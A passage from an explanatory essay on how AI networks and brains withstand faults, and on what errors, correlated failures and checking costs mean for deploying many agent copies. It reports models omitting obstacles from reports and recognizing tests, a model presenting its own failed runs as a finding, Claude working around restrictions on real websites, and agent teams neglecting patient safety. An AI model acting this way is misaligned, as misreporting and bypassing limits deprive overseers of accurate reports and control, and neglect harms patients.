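This time OpenAI caught the fault before release. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and a related model, Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) says that both took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. On most other alignment tests, they scored about the same. OpenAI then used the easiest kind of repair, adding instructions to Codex, and this substantially reduced the omissions.

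The comparison with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show how much of GPT-6.1's particular fault OpenAI removed. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing tests, so its better behavior in them is harder to interpret. OpenAI had a model it was willing to sell within two months, which is fast, but one measure of honesty got worse while another kind of behavior improved.

### What a developer can do that a doctor can't

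A developer can restore an earlier version of a model, or test a repair on a thousand copies and, if it works, apply it to every instance. Doctors can't do any of this with an injured brain, although the brain can partly recover by itself.

Saved versions are the most dependable of these advantages. The old weights cost almost nothing to store, and the developer already knows how they behave. The developer can also try riskier repairs than a brain surgeon can, because restoring the old weights undoes a failed attempt.

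Trials on copies can show that a fault has become rare. If a fault occurs in a fraction *p* of requests, the probability of seeing none in *n* independent trials is about e<sup>−*pn*</sup>. This falls to 5 percent when *pn* is 3, so it takes about 3 million trials without the fault to be reasonably sure that it occurs less than once in a million requests. At 1,000 output tokens per trial and the $12 to $60 per million tokens that Epoch AI assumed for Kimi and Claude Opus, those trials would cost $36,000 to $180,000. A large AI company could easily afford that many trials, which no doctor could run on a patient.

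A developer may need to run millions of trials to find rare faults in a network. ChatGPT handled billions of messages a day in 2025, so a fault that occurred once in a million messages would have appeared thousands of times a day. But trials can reveal a fault only if they resemble real use and somebody can recognize the fault in the answers. An update that made GPT-4o flatter its users passed its trials because none of them measured flattery.

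The owner can also spread the cost of a repair over every instance, like the cost of training. A $10 million repair to a network with a million instances costs $10 per instance. Therapy that cures one person doesn't cure anyone else, so treating a million patients at $1,000 each would cost $1 billion. The owner of a large fleet can therefore afford to spend much more on a single fault than a comparison of one network with one brain would suggest.

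Distributing a repair still takes time. Anthropic had its routing fix ready on September 4, 2025, but didn't finish installing it on its own services and Google's cloud until September 16, and was still installing it on Amazon's after that. Customers who have fine-tuned an old version may have to repeat that training on the repaired one. Nobody can force an update on people who have downloaded an open-weight model, so faulty copies can stay in use as long as somebody wants to run them.

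## How do brains and artificial networks withstand damage?

Every fault in the last section left the network's parts in place. Brains and networks can also lose parts, and both run on hardware that fails. A fair comparison has to match missing neurons with missing weights, and a dying body with a broken server.

### Aging and injured brains

The neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain that handles much of perception, planning and speech, has roughly 20 billion neurons. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports averages of 19 billion for women and 23 billion for men in 94 healthy Danes aged 18 to 93. Individual counts ranged from 14.7 billion to 32 billion, so some people apparently live normally with less than half as many of these neurons as others.

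People lose fairly few neurons with age. Post-mortem counts cited in *Regional specificity of MRI contrast parameter changes in normal ageing* show about 10 percent fewer neocortical neurons in old age. A loss of 2 billion over 70 years would be about 78,000 a day, or nearly one a second. Few if any grow back, but no single one seems to matter much. Some regions lose a larger share, such as the front of the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement and loses about 40 percent of two important cell types. Cheung and Fogarty (2026) say in *The evidence for old age motor neuron death* that the extent of loss among the motor neurons that drive the muscles remains underexplored.

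Brains can also survive losing a very large part at once. To stop severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a whole cerebral hemisphere, usually in childhood. The largest study covered by *Motor Recovery After a Hemispherectomy* followed 115 children for an average of six years, and 83 percent of them could walk independently at the end. Weakness on one side of the body, which nearly all of them had before surgery, got worse in 36 percent, stayed the same in 54 percent and improved in 10 percent.

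Thinking and language often survive too. *The role of early immunotherapy in Rasmussen’s encephalitis* reviews operations for a disease that inflames one hemisphere. In a 2024 study of 44 patients, cognitive function stayed stable in 64 percent. In a smaller series, all six patients recovered a verbal IQ above 70, which the review counts as normal.

These are favorable cases, because disease had already damaged the hemisphere surgeons removed, and the healthy one may have taken over some of its functions beforehand. Age and timing also matter. *Peri-Insular Hemispherotomy* cites a study of 25 children under three in which a longer wait for surgery was the only avoidable predictor of worse cognitive outcomes. An adult who suddenly lost a healthy hemisphere would do far worse.

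Strokes are closer to that case, since they kill healthy tissue within hours. In the Copenhagen Stroke Study, published in 1995, 95 percent of patients had reached their best level of everyday function within about 13 weeks. The dead tissue doesn't grow back, so surviving parts of the brain take over what they can, and many patients stay disabled.

A brain can also work badly without visible injury, as in depression. Doctors then have much the same problem as the developers of a faulty network. Doctors can't find the responsible connections, so they try one treatment after another. In the American STAR*D trial (2006), patients could try up to four in succession. About a third reached remission on the first drug, meaning their symptoms nearly disappeared. The investigators estimated that 67 percent would reach remission after four treatments if nobody dropped out, but Pigott and colleagues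 reanalyzed the data in 2023 and put the figure at 35 percent.

### What nobody can restore

Losing even a small number of neurons can be devastating if they are in the wrong place. In Alzheimer's disease, some of the earliest damage is in the entorhinal cortex, which passes information to and from the brain's memory system. *Early neurone loss in Alzheimer’s disease* found that healthy old people had an average of about 678,000 neurons in one layer of this region, roughly one for every 30,000 neurons in the neocortex. The study also found cell loss in patients who had mild symptoms but not yet dementia.

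Some memories that seem lost early in Alzheimer's disease may still exist. In 2016, Dheeraj Roy and colleagues at MIT studied mice that had a version of the disease and couldn't remember where they had received a shock. When the researchers used light to activate the cells that had been active during the shock, the mice froze in fear. No such treatment exists for people, and it couldn't recover a memory once the cells and connections that held it were gone.

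Brain death is just as final. Without a blood supply, the brain starts to suffer permanent damage within minutes. In 2019, researchers at Yale restored some cell activity in pigs' brains four hours after slaughter, but saw no sign of the coordinated electrical activity that goes with awareness. Even if machines could keep the rest of the body alive, nobody has a record from which to rebuild what the brain had learned.

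### Deleting layers from a network

Researchers often delete parts of language models on purpose, usually to make them cheaper to run. A model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the running result *x* and adds a correction:

*x*<sub>new</sub> = *x* + *f*(*x*).

If the correction is small, the next layer receives nearly the same input without it. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) found the run of layers whose output was most like its input, deleted it and briefly fine-tuned the rest. They could remove almost half of Llama-2-70B's 80 layers before its score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell to the level of guessing. The limit was about 35 percent for Mistral 7B and only 20 percent for the Qwen models. The method in *The Structural Scalpel* (2025) removed 30 percent of Llama3-70B and kept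 91 percent of its average performance.

Networks are less robust than these results suggest. Gromov and colleagues found that any deletion harmed mathematical reasoning, and later work has confirmed that the harm can persist after retraining. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tried to repair damaged models by training them on the intact models' answers to school mathematics problems. Removing layers cut a Llama model's score from 79.3 percent to 0.9 percent, and retraining raised it only to 51.5 percent. A Qwen model's score fell from 89.4 percent to 2.1 percent and recovered to 65.2 percent. Removing certain single layers impaired arithmetic as simple as (7 + 5) − 6.

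Other abilities survive but become harder to use. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, set half the weights in Qwen3-8B to zero. When they asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model answered "Around 1427" and the damaged one "the 15th century." Like the mice, the damaged model still held some answers that it could no longer produce unaided. It picked the right date from a list, and the first token of that date ranked third among its predictions when it answered freely. Accuracy fell by only 1.1 percentage points in English but by 21.3 points in Swahili. On a smaller set of Swahili questions, adding one worked example to the prompt cut the gap between the two models from 23.5 points to 5.5.

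Damaged models that reason at length can reach the correct answer but then loop without committing to it, as *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) describes.

### One weight among billions

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a much smaller weak point. Removing just one of Llama-7B's nearly 7 billion weights made the model produce gibberish. This weight creates an unusually strong signal that every later layer receives. Without it, the model gives too much probability to words such as "the." For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81 percent, while the damaged model's most likely next word was "the," at 9 percent.

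Most models that Yu and colleagues examined had no more than three such weights, and none had more than six. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) reproduced the collapse in all five models for which they used the published locations. In five others they removed the largest weights instead, which had no effect. They take this as evidence that not every model has the weakness. That is possible, but they may have missed the critical weight, which Yu and colleagues had already shown needn't be one of the largest.

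Parts can also be critical as a group when no single one is critical alone. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, silenced neurons, the units whose signals the weights combine, and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step. An undamaged small Llama model had a perplexity of 17.9. Silencing any one of a group of four neurons raised it to at most 18.5, and silencing any three raised it to at most 24.9, but silencing all four raised it to 1.6 million. Qin and colleagues found similar groups, of 3 to 45 neurons, in all 21 models they tested.

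The same contrast appears in models made of many sub-networks, called experts, only a few of which work on each token. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) removed the half of the experts that contributed least in Kimi-K2, a model with a trillion weights, and the model's programming scores fell by no more than 2 percent. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead removed ten of the experts that produced the most extreme signals in DeepSeek-R1, which ruined the model.

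| Model | Critical part removed | Average score before | Average score after | Score after removing other parts instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 1 weight | 70.1 | 35.1 | 69.2 (7,000 other large weights) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 experts | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 (random experts) |

Accidental damage is unlikely to hit a critical weight. If a model has six critical weights among 7 billion, deleting one weight at random hits a critical one about once in 1.2 billion tries. A saboteur who knows the locations is a bigger danger. An owner with an intact copy of the file can put the weight back. Even without the original value, a little training can repair most of the harm. In one test on the small model OLMo-1B, deleting a critical weight raised perplexity from 17 to 2,884, and 400 training steps on a laptop brought it down to 25. The training spread the lost function over many other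 weights, somewhat as a brain might, rather than restoring the old value.

### When chips fail

Chips break often enough that engineers have to plan for failures in large training runs. In 2024, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. Hardware caused 78 percent of them, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). That is only one interruption for every 5.8 years of a single chip's work, but all the chips usually work in step, so one failure stops the rest.

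Checkpoints make this affordable. Without them, Meta would have needed 54 days in a row with no failure, at a rate of nearly eight failures a day. With them, a crash destroys only the work done since the last save. If a developer saves every *s* minutes, needs *r* minutes to restart and has a failure every *m* minutes, the fraction of time lost is about

(*s*/2 + *r*)/*m*.

At Meta's 2024 rate of one failure every 186 minutes, a training run that saved every 10 minutes and took 10 minutes to restart would lose 8 percent of its time. Each failure would waste an average of 5 minutes of unsaved work, plus the 10 minutes of restarting. Meta kept its actual losses below 10 percent.

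Dealing with failures took up 56 percent of the training time for OPT-175B, an earlier Meta model, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a recent job with about 32,000 chips lost only 3 to 5 percent. With 100,000 chips, though, they expect a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole cluster takes up to 10 of those minutes, so training would proceed only 44 percent of the time. They propose dividing the cluster into groups that each train on their own share of the data. When a chip fails, only its group stops, and it catches up later by fetching the current weights from the others. In a test with about 98,000 chips, this raised the share of time spent training to 80 percent.

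Some failures don't require a repair. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 19 large jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7 percent of failures, and a study of a 256-chip cluster in which it resolved 73 percent. Other failures need a reset, a repair or replacement parts. IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, and the supplier had to fix many of the faults. Neyer was right that the machines depend on people for such repairs.

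### Errors that raise no alarm

A chip can also produce a wrong number and keep working. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) traces it mostly to defects that show up only under certain conditions or after long use. Reported figures cover only the errors that somebody noticed. Meta blamed silent data corruption for six of the interruptions in 2024, and Google estimated that it happened every week or two while training Gemini, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026).

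A crash is easier to deal with than a silent error because training stops at once and the last checkpoint is still good. After a silent error, training continues from the wrong number, and every later checkpoint may contain the damage. Suppose a $500 million run lasts 54 days and engineers discover on day 13 that a chip corrupted the weights on day 10. Returning to a clean checkpoint loses three days of work, worth about $28 million. If they never discover the error, the damage may remain in the finished model.

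Finding the source of a numerical fault is slow. On Meta's 32,000-chip job, such faults, including silent ones, caused 37 of 678 interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 to seven servers, but the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring weights out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped above 10 million. Deletion experiments don't capture this kind of damage because setting a weight to zero only removes it from the calculation, whereas a weight of 10 million can overwhelm everything around it.

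Many silent errors are harmless, because training already involves a lot of random variation and later steps can correct a small mistake. To handle the harmful ones, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, repeat the latest training step whenever they detect a suspicious update. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found that errors are especially persistent in the part of the model that determines which earlier words are relevant. Their protection adds 1.65 to 6.76 percent to the running time, which would cost $8 million to $34 million on a $500 million run. Both groups tested only small models, with at most 1.3 billion weights.

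### Which damage does each survive better?

Damaged networks fail somewhat differently from damaged brains. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, deleted weights from five small models and scored 112,426 of their answers for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after a brain injury. They compared these answers with 6,000 samples of human speech, most of them from people with aphasia. Every symptom they tested for appeared in the models, but in very different proportions from those in the human samples. Larger models withstood damage better. In a model with 7 billion weights, damage to one component of a single layer caused no symptoms that the test could detect.

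Brains seem to cope better than current artificial networks with losing a large part. The comparison isn't exact, because surgeons remove diseased tissue and researchers tend to remove the layers that matter least, but both choices limit the harm. Most of the children in the hemispherectomy study could walk afterwards, and nobody had to work out which neurons should take over. A current model that has lost a quarter of its layers doesn't recover until somebody retrains it, and retraining may restore little more than half of its mathematical ability.

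Networks survive the loss of their hardware far better than brains do. At the failure rate of Meta's 2024 training run, an instance running on four chips would stop about once every 17 months, much more often than a human brain dies. But its owner could have the same weights running on another server within minutes. If the only data center storing the weights burned down, the network would be lost permanently, so a careful owner keeps a second copy somewhere else.

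## Do errors and shared faults limit how many are put to use?

A company with a million copies of an agent may be able to use only a few thousand if people have to check everything they do. Suppose checking a result takes a person a quarter of the time the agent spent producing it. One person can then check the work of four agents, so a company with 1,000 checkers can use 4,000 agents, however little a copy costs. If the agents become reliable enough that the company checks only one result in a hundred, the same staff can supervise 400,000.

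Skipping the checks too early is expensive. Take a four-hour job that would cost $480 at the $120 an hour Ord assumes for a software engineer. An agent does it for $20 and succeeds half the time. If an hour of checking costs $120 and catches every failure, the company gains an average of

0.5 × $480 − $20 − $120 = $100.

Without the check, if each unnoticed failure does $1,000 of damage, it loses an average of $280.

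### Longer tasks, lower odds

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule for how often agents fail. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. Its probability of finishing a task of length *t* is then

2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>,

where *h* is its half-life, which equals METR's 50 percent time horizon. An agent with a half-life of four hours succeeds 89 percent of the time on 40-minute tasks, 50 percent on four-hour tasks and 25 percent on eight-hour tasks. The rule makes sense if a long task is a chain of steps and one failure ruins the whole chain. It also explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to finish a two-day job.

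High reliability is possible only on much shorter tasks. The same agent succeeds 80 percent of the time on 77-minute tasks and 99 percent of the time on tasks of three and a half minutes.

The rule fitted METR's early data fairly well, but not perfectly. It predicts that an agent's 80 percent horizon is about a third of its 50 percent horizon, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that it was between a sixth and a quarter. METR's human testers didn't follow the rule either. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, their success would have fallen to 0.4 percent on 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20 percent. (Ord's essay gives 6.25 percent, but that is the prediction for six hours.)

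In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate. As he explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Gus Hamilton had fitted a curve with one more parameter, *k*:

2<sup>−*x*</sup>, where *x* = (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If *k* is 1, this is the original rule. If *k* is lower, failures become less frequent as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With the 50 percent horizon fixed at four hours in each case, the success rates are:

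| Task length | Constant rate | Agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 89% | 79% | 70% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 40 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

The newer curve predicts higher success rates than METR's on long tasks and lower rates on short ones. It puts the 99 percent horizon of a four-hour agent at about 12 seconds. But METR's curve fits the data slightly better, and Ord says it gives a 99 percent horizon about 20 times as long, or four minutes in this case. He concludes that nobody really knows how long a task agents can do with 99 percent reliability.

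This is the skeptics' best argument about reliability. METR found in 2025 that time horizons doubled about every seven months. If that pace continues and the failure rate is constant, agents will do four-hour tasks with 99 percent reliability about three and a half years after they first manage them half the time. With a *k* of 0.6, the wait is nearly six years. The first few years could pass before owners trust an artificial mind with work that has to be right and that nobody can check.

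Even the finding that failures become less frequent as a task goes on is uncertain, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose that, at every task length, half the tasks have a half-life of 16 hours and the other half have a half-life of one hour. Agents would finish 45 percent of four-hour tasks and 36 percent of eight-hour tasks, whereas a single constant failure rate would predict 20 percent for the eight-hour tasks. The failure rate would seem to fall even though it was constant within each task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that success curves like METR's can't distinguish a falling failure rate from a mix of easier and harder tasks.

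Zhao also tested whether the same steps get harder inside a longer task. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, worked through chains of simple calculations in which each step used the previous answer. It got the first 24 steps all right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 when the task continued to 48 steps. A second model showed a larger drop. Much of the decline seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao supplied the correct halfway value and asked for the second half as a new task, Qwen3-8B's error rate returned to that of a short task.

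An owner can make long jobs more reliable by dividing them up, provided a person or program checks the intermediate results. The best way to divide a job depends on the work. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a constant failure rate per step fit best for 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then failed abruptly.

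### Easy questions and real jobs

AI models still make errors on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are simple for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one earlier model had failed. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and the researchers calculated that these five models would get all four variants right, four times each, 86 percent of the time on average. About three-quarters of all wrong answers came from misreading images.

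People did worse on a single try. Four people answered the original question in each group, without tools, and were right 90.8 percent of the time. Even that figure is inflated, because Kelly and colleagues had removed questions that fewer than three of the four people solved. The human score was 80.3 percent before the removal. But nobody asked the same person all four variants four times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86 percent.

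Real jobs are much harder for models than these questions. Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

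A score of 65 percent doesn't mean the company can hand over 65 percent of the work. In an earlier round, GPT-6 Astra set an experiment's token budget too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, and it then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reviewer would have to understand the experiment to catch that. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) call such a result "still a failed task," because a person has to find and fix each mistake.

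Claude Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch AI dropped that task from its test and now partly automates it. The sample is small, with only 11 tasks in the October round (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and the employee standard isn't a measured human error rate. Still, this example suggests that use may rise suddenly, one kind of task at a time, as models become reliable enough at each.

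Freelance projects have been harder still. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reports that in late 2025 the best agent completed 2.5 percent of a set of paid projects to a professional standard. By mid-2026 the figure was still below 5 percent. These tests predate the latest models. After using one of those models, Mollick (2026) called it "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* and thought its weaknesses were no longer simple errors.

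### When the checkers are copies

Checking would cost much less if copies could check each other's work. Three checkers that each miss half of all errors will together miss only one in eight if their misses are independent. But identical copies may all miss the same half, and then the second and third add nothing.

Separate runs of a strong model seem to fail on nearly the same questions. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8 percent of Kelly and colleagues' questions correctly on one try. Given four tries at each question, it got at least one right answer on 97.9 percent. If its errors had been independent, that figure would have been nearly 100 percent.

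Kelly and colleagues' data also allow a rough comparison with four different people. The table gives the share of questions on which all four answers were right, and what that share would be if errors were independent or if the four answers were always right or wrong together.

| | If independent | If always together | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four runs of GPT-6.2 Astra | 91.5% | 97.8% | 97.5% |
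| Four runs of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 22.3% | 68.7% | 52.6% |
| Four people | 41.6% | 80.3% | 50.5% |

The people answered a different set of questions, including some that the researchers later removed, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the models'. The more useful comparison is where the last figure falls between the other two. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it is almost at the upper end. For people, it is less than a quarter of the way up, so four people catch many of each other's mistakes. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model tested, falls between GPT-6.2 Astra and people.

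Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because they can make the same errors. In one group of Kelly and colleagues' questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although they rarely failed the other three. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time, despite having no publicly stated connection. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

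An older study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found the same pattern across 37 models. All of them got the same 160 of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions wrong. If they had picked at random among the nine wrong options, the most popular wrong answer to each question would have drawn about 23 percent of the models. The actual share ranged from about 23 to 100 percent. Some of these wrong answers may also tempt people, but the study had no human comparison group.

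This reduces the value of a panel of AI judges. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, their combined verdict is worth about as much as that of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. At a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are worth two. One of the papers cited in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) has the title *Nine judges, two effective votes*.

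A human checker may therefore catch more errors than several extra copies would. In Kelly and colleagues' test, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. But if only people can catch certain errors, the number of people available to check again limits how many agents a company can use.

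Human brains owe much of this variety to having learned separately. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of form, and each of 1,000 clerks misreads a different kind. Then only one clerk gets any particular form wrong. If 1,000 instances share a single fault, they all misread the same kind. The average error rate is the same, but if that kind of form suddenly becomes common, every instance fails at once. However, a failure that large is easy to notice, and one repair may be enough for every instance.

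### Nobody's job

Instances can also fail together in ways that a single instance doesn't. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sometimes one agent did the whole job, and sometimes a manager divided it among eight programmers, all running on the same model.

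The program was supposed to catch 95 percent of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. With 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, it had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Sending the other 73 home cost $500 each, which brought the average to $1,445. The agents had to decide which goal to give up.

Teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models didn't always have larger gaps. In building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17.

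The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they saw that it would harm patients, they were more likely to treat the problem as someone else's. In the sepsis task, differences in whether agents tested the program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap.

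Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any agent's code. This is encouraging because it takes no retraining, and hospitals and airlines organize people in much the same way. People in groups also leave problems to each other. The study covered only Claude models and tasks in which safety conflicted with another goal.

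### Stopping everything at once

Developers have already halted work because of faults. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

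Anthropic imposed a narrower restriction in October. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

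Both measures applied to the companies' own research and testing, not to the models their customers were using. Customers also kept access to older models when OpenAI decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. So far, faults of this kind have delayed new models and restricted what they can reach, but they haven't led to a mass shutdown of models already in use.

A serious fault could limit how many artificial minds are put to use. If one of a million identical instances turned out to be dangerous, their owner might have to stop them all, whereas an employer doesn't have to send every human worker home because one is dangerous. A company that relied on that model for half its work would lose that half at once. It could keep a second model from another developer in reserve, although the second might share some of the first one's faults.

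### Demand, trust or compute?

People keep using more AI despite its known errors. HCAMag reports that companies are deploying agents faster than researchers can test them. Many users avoid the worst problems by choosing suitable work. For example, a programmer can run code to see whether it works, and someone who asks for ten advertising slogans can throw nine away. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* recommends that businesses give agents narrow, well-defined tasks, after a test in which agents scored 26.2 percent overall.

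For the work people already trust models to do, compute seems to limit how many are in use. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about three times as fast as the capacity to produce them, and customers have run into usage limits. If distrust were the main limit today, chips would be idle. Distrust mostly affects which jobs people give them.

Price matters too, and it results partly from scarce compute. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, say that Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. Shiller may still be right that demand will eventually be the limit, once chips are plentiful and people have all the digital companions and assistants they want.

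Lack of trust could become the main limit on using artificial minds for long, unsupervised work with serious consequences, such as running a hospital ward. Cautious owners might put few of them to work for years, even if they were cheap to copy and run, because a person would have to check each decision.

Errors can also increase the number of instances running. If an agent needs two attempts at a job and a third instance checks the result, three instances do the work of one reliable agent. A fleet of 30 million would then do the work of at most 10 million reliable agents, and less if the checkers missed the same mistakes as the agents they checked.
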